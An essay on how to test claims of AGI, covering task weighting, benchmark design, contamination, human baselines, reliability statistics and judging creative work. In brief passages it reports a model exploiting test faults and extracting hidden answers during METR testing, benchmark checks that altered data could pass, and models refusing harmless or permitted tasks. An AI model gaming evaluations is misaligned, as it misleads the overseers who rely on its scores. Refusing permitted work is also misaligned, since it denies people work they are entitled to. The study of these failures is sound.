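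Counting tasks doesn't avoid the choice of how to weight them. "Fix a bug" is one task or fifty, depending on whether the list has a separate entry for each programming language, while "teach a child to read" seems like a single task but takes two years. Splitting software work into more tasks gives it more weight. Wages and hours don't depend on how the list is split, but they can give different weights to the same work. Raising one's own children is unpaid, so it gets no weight if tasks are weighted by pay and a lot if they are weighted by hours.

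In *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis publishes the weights behind its index, which ranks models by a single number. In June 2026, the index gave a quarter of its weight to coding and another quarter to "knowledge work", such as preparing files for a client. Programmers make up far less than a quarter of any country's workforce, though the weighting may suit people who buy AI mainly to write code. Readers who prefer other weights can work out how the ranking would change.

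### Weighting every possible environment

Legg and Hutter's definition of 2007 is the boldest attempt to avoid drawing up a list. It covers every environment that a computer can run and gives simpler ones more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
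| μ (mu) | One environment, such as a game: a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) (upsilon) | The agent's universal intelligence |

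The weighting is a version of Occam's razor that heavily favors simple environments. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10⁻³⁰ of the other's weight. A realistic simulation of a school would need an enormous program, so an agent that ran the school well would add almost nothing to its score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a given environment.

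Bennett also objects that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Consider only two environments, a maze and a card game. Suppose that on one reference machine the maze's program is 3 bits long and the card game's is 6. An agent that is perfect in the maze and fails completely at cards then scores 1/8, while an agent with the opposite abilities scores 1/64. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the ranking reverses. For any two such machines, the lengths provably differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But if that number is 100, the weights can still differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

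In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of programming language can badly distort the scores. They constructed machines on which a very short program produces an environment that rewards the agent for following a certain routine and stops rewarding it forever once it departs from that routine. On such a machine, an agent that blindly follows the routine scores close to the maximum, even if the routine is to press the same button repeatedly. Leike and Hutter concluded that this measure of intelligence is subjective. There is no agreed definition of a "natural" machine that we could use to rule these out as contrived. Someone must therefore still choose the weights, now by choosing a programming language instead of a list of tasks.

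### What the impossibility theorems prove

According to *The Relativity of AGI*, a claim of AGI is undefined until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and tools. An agent then counts as AGI if it meets nine conditions, which include succeeding on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution, adapting within a task, carrying learning from one task to another, and accurately judging its own chances of success.

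One theorem shows that an agent can be AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof uses one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight on each in turn. This is an extreme version of the software and teaching example. The proof is correct but not specific to AGI, since the same argument would apply to the claim that somebody is good at sport.

In another theorem, the paper says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can remove an agent's AGI status, but its proof only covers changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose that an AGI may fail at most 5% of tasks, and that an agent fails 1%. If we move a share η (eta) of the weight onto a task it can't do, its failure rate becomes 0.01(1 − η) + η, which exceeds 5% once η is greater than about 4%. Moving a share η of the weight can't raise the failure rate by more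 than η, so an agent whose failure rate is well below the limit will still pass after a slight change in the distribution.

According to a further theorem, no finite set of observations can settle the matter for every possible distribution. The proof relies on the claim that an evaluator can't reliably distinguish a distribution on which the agent never fails from one on which it fails slightly too often. This is wrong for large samples. If the agent fails 6% of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 random tasks is only 0.2% (0.94¹⁰⁰). But no finite sample can reliably show whether an agent is within the limit if its failure rate lies almost exactly on it.

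The paper's undecidability result is based on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no program can correctly determine from the code of every possible program whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, and that some agents are AGI and others aren't. It concludes that no program can certify AGI without error, so an agent can't certify itself without error either.

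This has little bearing on practical tests. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas the paper's definition gives every agent a limited budget, so testers can run an agent until its time is up. They also only need to test one system on a sample of tasks, with a known risk of error, and the theorems don't rule that out. But nobody can certify that a system is AGI for all tasks and all weightings.

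### Separating generality from capability

An average can conceal the pattern of a system's failures even when everybody agrees on the weights. A system that does every easy task and no hard ones may have the same average as a system that succeeds and fails at random. Dhar and colleagues, who define generality as an average, therefore also borrow a measure from earlier research that separates generality from capability. It arranges tasks by difficulty, h, and uses ψ(h) (psi) for the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system completes. In the original version,

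capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve that plots success against difficulty. Spread measures how far that curve departs from a step, where the system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails every harder one.

On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, a system that does every task up to 5 and none above it has a capability of 5, a spread of 0 and therefore infinite generality. A system that does half the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is only 0.2. A third system, which does every task up to difficulty 2 and none above it, is perfectly general but not very capable. People who think the early language models were AGI have something like this third system in mind.

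Dhar and colleagues' own formula lacks this property. They calculate spread around the average difficulty of the tasks a system completes, so a system that does everything up to difficulty 5 has more spread than one that does everything only up to difficulty 2. By their formula, the weaker system is about four times as general.

The original measure needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale is as open to dispute as the choice of weights. People find it hard to multiply two twelve-digit numbers and easy to recognise a friend, while for a calculator it is the other way round. On a scale based on human results, the successes of a machine with different strengths will look scattered. The measure still suggests a better claim than one about "most tasks", which is that a system completes at least 95% of the tasks in every field up to a stated difficulty. Very poor results in one field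 would refute that claim, even if the average was high.

### How three benchmarks select work

OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and several benchmarks try to sample such work. Their designers have chosen the tasks in very different ways.

*GDPval* draws its tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI chose 44 occupations within those sectors and had experienced workers write 1,320 tasks. Experts in each occupation compare the results and say which they prefer.

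Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam from the US government's classification of occupations. They kept the jobs that people do mainly on a computer, grouped them into 55 fields, and collected 1,490 tasks from projects that experts had already completed. Every field has at least one task, however few people work in it. By Sun and colleagues' count, *GDPval* covers 16 of the 55 fields, and 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13.

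Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reject both approaches in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks already don't justify the price of a top model. They chose 11 domains where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and AI research itself, and worked with 14 specialised companies to write 206 tasks. They deliberately left out government and real estate, two of *GDPval*'s nine sectors.

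| Benchmark | Basis for choosing work | What the choice favours | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Sectors' share of US output | Common office work in large sectors | Small sectors and unpaid work |
| Agents' Last Exam | A classification of occupations | Breadth, including rare specialisms | Work without a checkable result |
| GDPx | Expected value of the best models | Difficult technical and financial work | Ordinary jobs that cheaper models can do |

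None of the three selections is right for every purpose. GDPx's makes sense for an investor who wants to know which company's model is ahead, but it is a poor basis for saying that AI can do most valuable work, because the designers picked domains by their value to AI rather than by their size. *GDPval*'s selection is closer to the charter, but it still covers no hands-on nursing or plumbing. Agents' Last Exam is best for finding fields where a system is unexpectedly weak. Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of two leading models by field. Computational mathematics was among the highest and education was the lowest, at under 25%, so the gap between software and teaching in the earlier example is realistic.

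### Saturation and contamination

Epoch AI, a research group, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025 with problems hard enough to occupy professional mathematicians. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the interactive games, rose almost as fast. Faisal gives the winning score in its competition as 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

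A saturated benchmark still supports the claim that a system can do the tasks it contains, but it no longer shows which of two systems is better, because the few remaining errors may come from faulty questions or bad luck.

Designers respond by writing harder tasks, but a low score on a deliberately difficult test is weak evidence of how much work a system can do. The best model scored 12% on GDPx at its launch, which Kan and colleagues present as a merit because it leaves room for later models to improve. Imagine a system that can do 900 tasks out of 1,000. If designers discard 886 of the tasks it can do and keep everything else, it will score 12%. People who hear only about the newest benchmarks will keep thinking that AI fails at most things.

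Contamination has the opposite effect, raising scores because the tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. In one test for it that Landgrebe and Smith describe, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models guessed it correctly, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the questions. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which found that no detection method is reliable in all cases.

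To limit contamination, the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro includes code that isn't publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it at release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a similar but older benchmark. Some of the drop must be due to difficulty, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, because the new tasks are also longer and harder. To isolate the effect of contamination, testers would need new tasks that people find exactly as hard as the old ones.

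Sun and colleagues released only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to replace the public ones from time to time. This makes it much harder to train on the answers, though anyone who tests a closed model still has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Secrecy doesn't prevent companies from choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will typically be about three points above the average.

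### When the test misses the point of the task

A new and difficult task can still be a bad test. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. In one task, the agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users to online storage. Six automatic tests check the result, including whether the script runs and whether a non-empty file appears in the right place. None of them compares the file with the original list, so a file of invented users would pass.

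Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 of them an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. They did not show that any model had done so, but a pass on these tasks is still weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a company's records. This weakness is easy to repair. When they added one check to the upload task, three altered scripts that had previously passed now failed.

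This is a failure of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its name suggests. To find such failures, Hua and colleagues recommend recording the kind of work a task represents, the conditions of the test, what the worker must hand over, and which parts of it are scored. If the instructions require something that isn't scored, the test has a gap. If they leave out something the work normally involves, the test may be sound, but the conclusion should be narrower. For instance, a *GDPval* task about managing a grant doesn't include getting the document signed off and filed, so a good result is much weaker evidence about managing grants than about drafting documents.

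Refusals raise a similar problem on GDPx. Safety filters blocked some of the leading models' work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, which lowered their totals. Kan and colleagues published a second ranking without those three domains and with partial credit in law and finance, and said one could argue for either. Which ranking to use depends on the claim being tested, because a refusal is a failure of the product that customers can use but doesn't show whether the underlying model could have done the task.

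### The pull towards work that is cheap to check

Agents' Last Exam gives examples of tasks it accepts and rejects. It rejects "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no objective way to check whether a game is good. It accepts a request to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, because software can compare the copy's maps, characters and events with the original's. This is sensible test design, but it means the task tests whether a system can copy a game rather than invent one.

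Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why checking becomes the bottleneck as AI improves. The cost of doing a task falls with the price of computing, but the cost of checking the result depends on scarce experts and on how long the truth takes to emerge. A programmer finds out within milliseconds that code doesn't compile. An investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good bet. They define a *measurability gap*,

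Δm = m_A − m_H

where m_A is the share of tasks that AI agents can do for less than a person's wage, and m_H is the share whose results people can afford to check. If agents can do 70% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 45%, the gap is 25 percentage points.

The gap alone can be misleading, because the tasks agents can do cheaply may not be the ones people can check. If agents can do 60% of tasks cheaply and people can check 60%, the gap is zero, but the two groups might share only 20% of tasks. Catalini and colleagues track this overlap separately and call it the verifiable share.

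Benchmark designers, like companies that use AI, must pay for every check, so they take most of their tasks from the part of work that is cheap to check. Suppose this part makes up 40% of all work and a system succeeds on 90% of it. Its success rate on all work could then be anywhere from 36%, if it fails at everything else, to 96%, if it never fails elsewhere, so the benchmark alone can't show whether the system succeeds on most work. Assuming the same 90% for the rest would probably be too generous, because developers can also use cheap checks to train their models, which gives the models the most practice on work that is cheap to check.

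Relying on short tasks with automatic scoring should particularly worry defenders of the system-level account. Memory, tools and cooperation should matter most in long projects with no fixed answer, which are the most expensive to check. Short tasks may therefore underestimate what a good system adds to its model. They may also miss failures that appear only after weeks of work.

ARC Prize acknowledges a limit of this kind in ARC-AGI-3, saying that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A player must discover a goal that is already fixed. After Astra's near-perfect score, ARC Prize said it was exploring how the next generation of benchmarks could test "open-ended innovation" and AI that improves itself. Case and Danger's paper on solving the puzzles without neural networks, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving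 is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, identifies ARC-AGI-4 as the test of innovation.

A test of invention will be hard to build. If its designers list the inventions they will accept, they are testing whether a system can find somebody else's idea. If they specify only a function, such as a device that lifts a given weight with the least material, they can measure success automatically and still leave the solution open. That would test an important kind of invention, but not the ability to notice a problem nobody had thought of.

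### What an imperfect benchmark can still establish

A flawed benchmark can refute a narrow claim if its flaws raise scores. Contamination and lax tests do this, so a system's failure in spite of them is more convincing. Faulty answer keys, crashes and refusals lower scores, which casts doubt on failures and makes successes more impressive. When Sun and colleagues published their results, no system had passed more than 2.6% of their hardest tasks. A few bad checks could not plausibly explain scores that low, and the results were enough to refute any claim that those systems could do all expert work on a computer.

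Agreement between benchmarks is also evidence. Suppose five benchmarks each have a 30% chance of giving a weak system a misleadingly high score, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all five do so is about 0.2% (0.3⁵). This is the best argument for taking high scores across many benchmarks seriously, even though each benchmark has known faults.

However, the reasons are usually related. If there is a 10% chance that some common fault raises all five scores, the chance that all five mislead is at least 10%, and adding a sixth benchmark with the same fault will not help. Public benchmarks share training data, and most concentrate on work that is easy to check. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tasks come from different sources and are scored in different ways, for example when the same system does best on exam questions, secret puzzles and clients' opinions of finished work. Benchmarks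 don't always agree. In 2025 Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the early ARC puzzles with users' votes between chatbots, and found that a model with a better score on one often did no better on the other.

### A checklist for reading a benchmark result

1. **Find the weights.** See how many tasks come from each field and how the designers combined the scores. Recalculate the total with weights that suit the claim. If the verdict changes, quote the separate scores instead.
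2. **Ask why these tasks are here.** Designers may have chosen them for their economic value, their difficulty or the ease of checking them. Look for the tasks they rejected as well.
3. **Compare the instructions with the scoring.** List what a client or colleague would need from the finished work, then mark the items that somebody or something checked.
4. **Look for earlier contact with the tasks.** Note when the designers published them, when the model's training ended, and how many versions of the system the company tried before reporting a score.
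5. **Check the top and bottom of the scale.** Near 100%, ask how many questions have faulty answers. Near zero, ask whether people can do the tasks at all, and whether refusals or crashes count as failures.
6. **Decide which way the known faults push the score.** A high score is convincing if the faults would have lowered it, and a low score if they would have raised it.
7. **Write down the narrowest claim that the result supports.** "This system passed 90% of these 200 tasks, under these conditions" is usually safe. For each step from there towards "most work", look for separate evidence.

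## Comparing with people and testing for consistency

A system that passes 90% of a well-chosen set of tasks may be worse at them than most people, or better than anyone. To find out, testers have to give people the same tasks, and the result depends on whom they recruit and what conditions they set. It also depends on whether testers count a single success as a pass, since a system may succeed at a task once and fail it later.

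### Which humans?

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale called Levels of AGI, which compares AI systems with skilled adults. A *competent* system does a task at least as well as 50% of them, an *expert* system 90%, and an *exceptional* system 99%. A *superhuman* system outperforms everyone. The level below competent is *emerging*, for systems about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging.

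The scale compares a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. The median surgeon can't draft a contract as well as the median lawyer, and neither can translate Portuguese as well as the median translator. Probably nobody reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, so even a competent AGI would be able to do a wider range of tasks well than any living person. That standard is sensible for a machine meant to replace workers in every occupation, but harsh for a claim of human-level intelligence.

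OpenAI's charter says only "outperform humans", which Morris and colleagues match with their exceptional level, the 99th percentile. The earlier sample claim about Astra required it to win 55% of its comparisons with experienced workers, which is close to the middle of the group. A system at the 70th percentile would easily meet the Astra standard but fall far short of the 99th percentile.

The standard can also be too low. As *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, a sample covering all ages and health conditions includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. AI may reach "human level" more easily when compared with that sample than with educated, healthy adults.

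Whether an AI system outperforms people can depend on whether the people work alone or together. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people should find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On the original questions that they kept, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the full set, so it outperforms one person. But four people had answered each original question, and at least three were always right, so a majority vote would have scored 100% and beaten Astra.

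The team's score was perfect largely because the researchers had thrown out every question that fewer than three people answered correctly. At least three people were right on 79.7% of the original 315 questions, which is no better than the 80.3% for a single person. There is a second reversal in Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where in the Standard harness it beat OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester but fell well short of the players who set the baseline.

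### Tools, time, pay and averages

People's results also depend on their tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Some used Claude Fable 5 and others used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group got as far in about 4.4 hours as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight. A baseline of people with AI help therefore goes out of date whenever a better model appears. Testing people without AI gives a baseline that lasts longer, but many programmers no longer work that way.

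Pay and time limits can also affect people's scores. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, while a bonus for correct answers rewards checking, so the same worker could score differently under each.

The choice of average can determine whether a system counts as faster than people, even with the same data. Suppose five workers take 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 hours over a task. The mean is 4 hours and the median is 2, so a system that takes 3 hours is faster than the mean but slower than the median. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives much less weight to the slowest person. Here it is the fifth root of the product of the five times, or about 2.2 hours.

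Readers can seldom check these choices. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them, the time allowed and any differences from the AI's test. Developers who skip the human baseline have to explain why. None of these items is specific to chemistry or biology, so the list would suit claims about AGI just as well.

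### Being right every time

A consistent system still succeeds when a task is repeated or reworded, and when the task is long. Kelly and colleagues tested repetition and rewording together. They arranged 544 questions into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout but keep the logic. They ran 18 models six times on every question, without tools.

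Their strictest score is the chance that four runs on each of a family's four questions would all be right. If c of the six runs on a question were right, the chance that four runs picked from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs from c. This equals 1 if all six runs were right, 5/15 (one third) if five were, and 1/15 if four were. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions to get the family's score. One wrong answer in a family's 24 runs therefore costs it two thirds of the credit.

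The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The table shows two of those five models and three weaker ones.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Four tries at all four questions, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
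| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Astra's score barely falls when questions are repeated, but it falls five points when they are reworded. If Astra made errors at random on 2.2% of runs, it would get 16 runs in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better than that because it gets the same few questions wrong nearly every time. Opus 5.5 is less consistent, and it also loses about four points because it refused some harmless questions.

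Models from different companies often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but few failed the other three. A system that took the majority answer from several models would get that variant wrong too. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning hardly helps with that. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strictest score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3.1 on vision.

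These results partly confirm Toby Walsh's prediction that people would find trivial things that the best models can't do. They don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. The researchers also excluded tools, so that they would test the model rather than the harness. An agent that could enlarge part of a picture might count the mugs correctly, so anyone making a claim about a whole system would have to rerun the test on that system.

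### Long tasks and time horizons

Small error rates add up over a long task, as they did for the agents writing a financial report. If a system succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete eight steps in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

METR's time horizon, used earlier to compare coding harnesses, is one measure of reliability on long tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors first do the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. In simplified form the curve is

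p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives time horizons for GPT-6 Astra of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures are provisional because they come from a Chinese business outlet, not METR's published estimates. Huxiu also describes them as the time Astra can work independently, which is a common misreading. A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

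If both figures are right, β is about 0.6, and we can extend the curve to higher standards.

| Required success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |
| 99% | about 19 seconds |

The last two rows are probably poor extrapolations. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. The real curve is therefore nearly flat where the 90% figure falls. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, a system with a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes people a day and a half of work can be unreliable on tasks that take them an hour or two.

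Progress can also look different at different success rates. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. By Huxiu's figures, the 50% horizon has grown about fivefold since then and the 80% horizon less than threefold. But METR says the two trends are very similar, and it has enlarged its set of tasks, so this comparison of two models is only suggestive.

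The human completion times behind METR's horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. However, the doubling time of horizons changes by less than 10%. METR's data are therefore much better evidence that AI is improving quickly than that any particular model has reached human level.

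Twelve hours is also near the limit of what METR can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test or extracted hidden answers, so its horizon depended heavily on how the testers scored those runs.

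METR's contractors know as little about a project as a new freelancer would, so they set a lower standard than a good employee would. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

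### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a company claims that its system fails at a certain kind of task less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. Testers therefore need 299 independent trials without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, they need 473 in total.

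Even a system that meets the standard will often fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs on one task are not. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of runs by

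1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs on the same task. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, ρ would be 2/3. Six runs on each of 100 tasks would then be worth only about 138 runs on separate tasks, rather than 600.

A claim of generality is harder to test because the system has to do well on many kinds of task. Suppose the system really is better than people in all 20 families of tasks, and the test for each family has a 95% chance of showing this. The chance that all 20 tests succeed is only 36% (0.95²⁰). For that chance to reach 95%, each test needs a 99.7% chance of success. If the system wins 60% of its comparisons with people, each family then needs about 480 comparisons instead of about 265. Both figures allow a 5% risk in each family of finding an advantage that isn't there.

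The number of comparisons is no obstacle for short questions with automatic marking. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers from their 18 models. But if each task takes a person a week, 480 comparisons in each of 20 families require 9,600 weeks of work, or about 200 working years, and wages of $38 million at $4,000 a week. Open-ended work also needs expert graders. If three of them spend half a day each on every comparison, grading takes another 60 working years.

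An independent evaluator can't afford this. A large AI company could, but it would be paying for an evaluation of its own product. It would also have to find 9,600 unrelated week-long tasks that no model had seen, and recruit enough experts to finish before a newer model made the result obsolete. If the tasks stay secret, the human results can be reused for later models, which spreads the cost. For very long tasks, testers often estimate how long people would take instead of measuring it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks with estimated times far longer than those in its original suite.

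A weaker claim is easier to test. If the system needs to show an advantage in only 18 of the 20 families, tests that each detect a real advantage 95% of the time are good enough, because a system with an advantage in all 20 would pass at least 18 of them 92% of the time. The sample claim about Astra is weaker still, since the groups in which Astra wins need to account for only half of all wages. When defenders of AGI say "all" or "every", their claim requires a test that even a system that met it would usually fail unless the samples were enormous.

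### People are inconsistent too

A defender of AGI can fairly reply that people also make careless mistakes, so a standard of 99% or 100% would rule out human intelligence as well. *Humanity's First Exam* supports this reply. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63%. All four runs of GPT-6.2 Astra were right on 97.5% of questions, and 16 of the 18 models scored above 63%. The selection of questions also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept questions that earlier models had failed and dropped those that people found hard.

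Single answers from four people don't show how consistent one person would be over four attempts. A careful person might be right every time, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test this. It is hard to test because people remember the question, whereas testers can reset a model between attempts.

METR's time horizons also treat people and agents differently. The human times come only from people who finished the task, while all of an agent's failures count against it. A 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't show that people succeed at more than half of 12-hour tasks. To show whether they do, METR would have to report how often its contractors failed or gave up, and whether they had as many attempts as the agent.

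One good reason to ask more of machines than of people is that a million copies of a model may all misread the same picture, whereas people tend to make different mistakes, so a colleague can often catch them. This matters a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model, but it doesn't justify a stricter definition of general intelligence for machines than for people. To test a claim that a system outperforms people, testers could give each person different questions from one family several weeks apart, and give the system the same questions with its memory cleared in between. A person or system would get credit only if every answer was right.

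## Judging creative work

A short story has no right answer, so testers can't score it by counting correct responses, as they can with a question about coffee mugs. Yet any definition of AGI that includes everything people can do must cover writing stories, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage includes writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, so somebody has to judge such work.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creative ideas as ones that are new, surprising and valuable. Tests usually measure only part of this. In April, for example, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful and creative" at professional tasks. A spokesperson told Axios in *AI's taste test* (2026) that the model's outputs were closer to what an experienced practitioner "would consider great work". This is a claim about value, and a panel of practitioners could test it. Their approval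 would not show that the work was new, since a designer can produce excellent slides without having a new idea.

### Why the three criteria have no fixed test

To show that an idea is new, a tester has to search everything that came before it. Boden made the task more manageable by distinguishing ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A schoolchild who works out Pythagoras's theorem alone has been creative only in the first sense. A model's training data may have included the idea, so testers need to know what was in that data to judge whether the model was creative in even the first sense.

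Surprise depends on what the judge expects. If a judge gives an idea probability p, its surprise in information theory is −log₂ p bits. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. For someone who has read them all, another river carries about 0.3 bits of surprise, while a glacier, which appeared in 2.9% of them, carries about 5.1. A reader who has never seen time compared to a river may find the comparison striking. Gibberish scores highest on this measure because nobody expects it, so surprise is worth having only in something valuable.

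People can take decades to recognize the value of a creative work. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime, and a panel of readers in 1851 might well have preferred a book that is now forgotten.

### Lay readers and trained readers

The usual way to judge creative work is to show people two pieces without saying who made them and ask which is better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that the answer depends on the reader. Graduates of creative writing programmes and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The judges were 28 readers with the same training as the human writers and 516 other college-educated readers. In a second round, the researchers used versions of ChatGPT, each fine-tuned (trained further)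 on one author's complete works.

| Readers | AI wins on style, prompted | AI wins on quality, prompted | AI wins on style, fine-tuned | AI wins on quality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, this squares the odds of choosing the AI passage, so a win rate of 74% becomes (0.74/0.26)², or about 8.

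General readers preferred the prompted models' writing to that of expert writers, while trained readers strongly preferred the experts' writing. Whether these results support the claim that AI writes better than experts therefore depends on which readers are counted. The models date from 2024, so the win rates are weak evidence about current systems, but a test of any newer model would still have to specify who the readers are.

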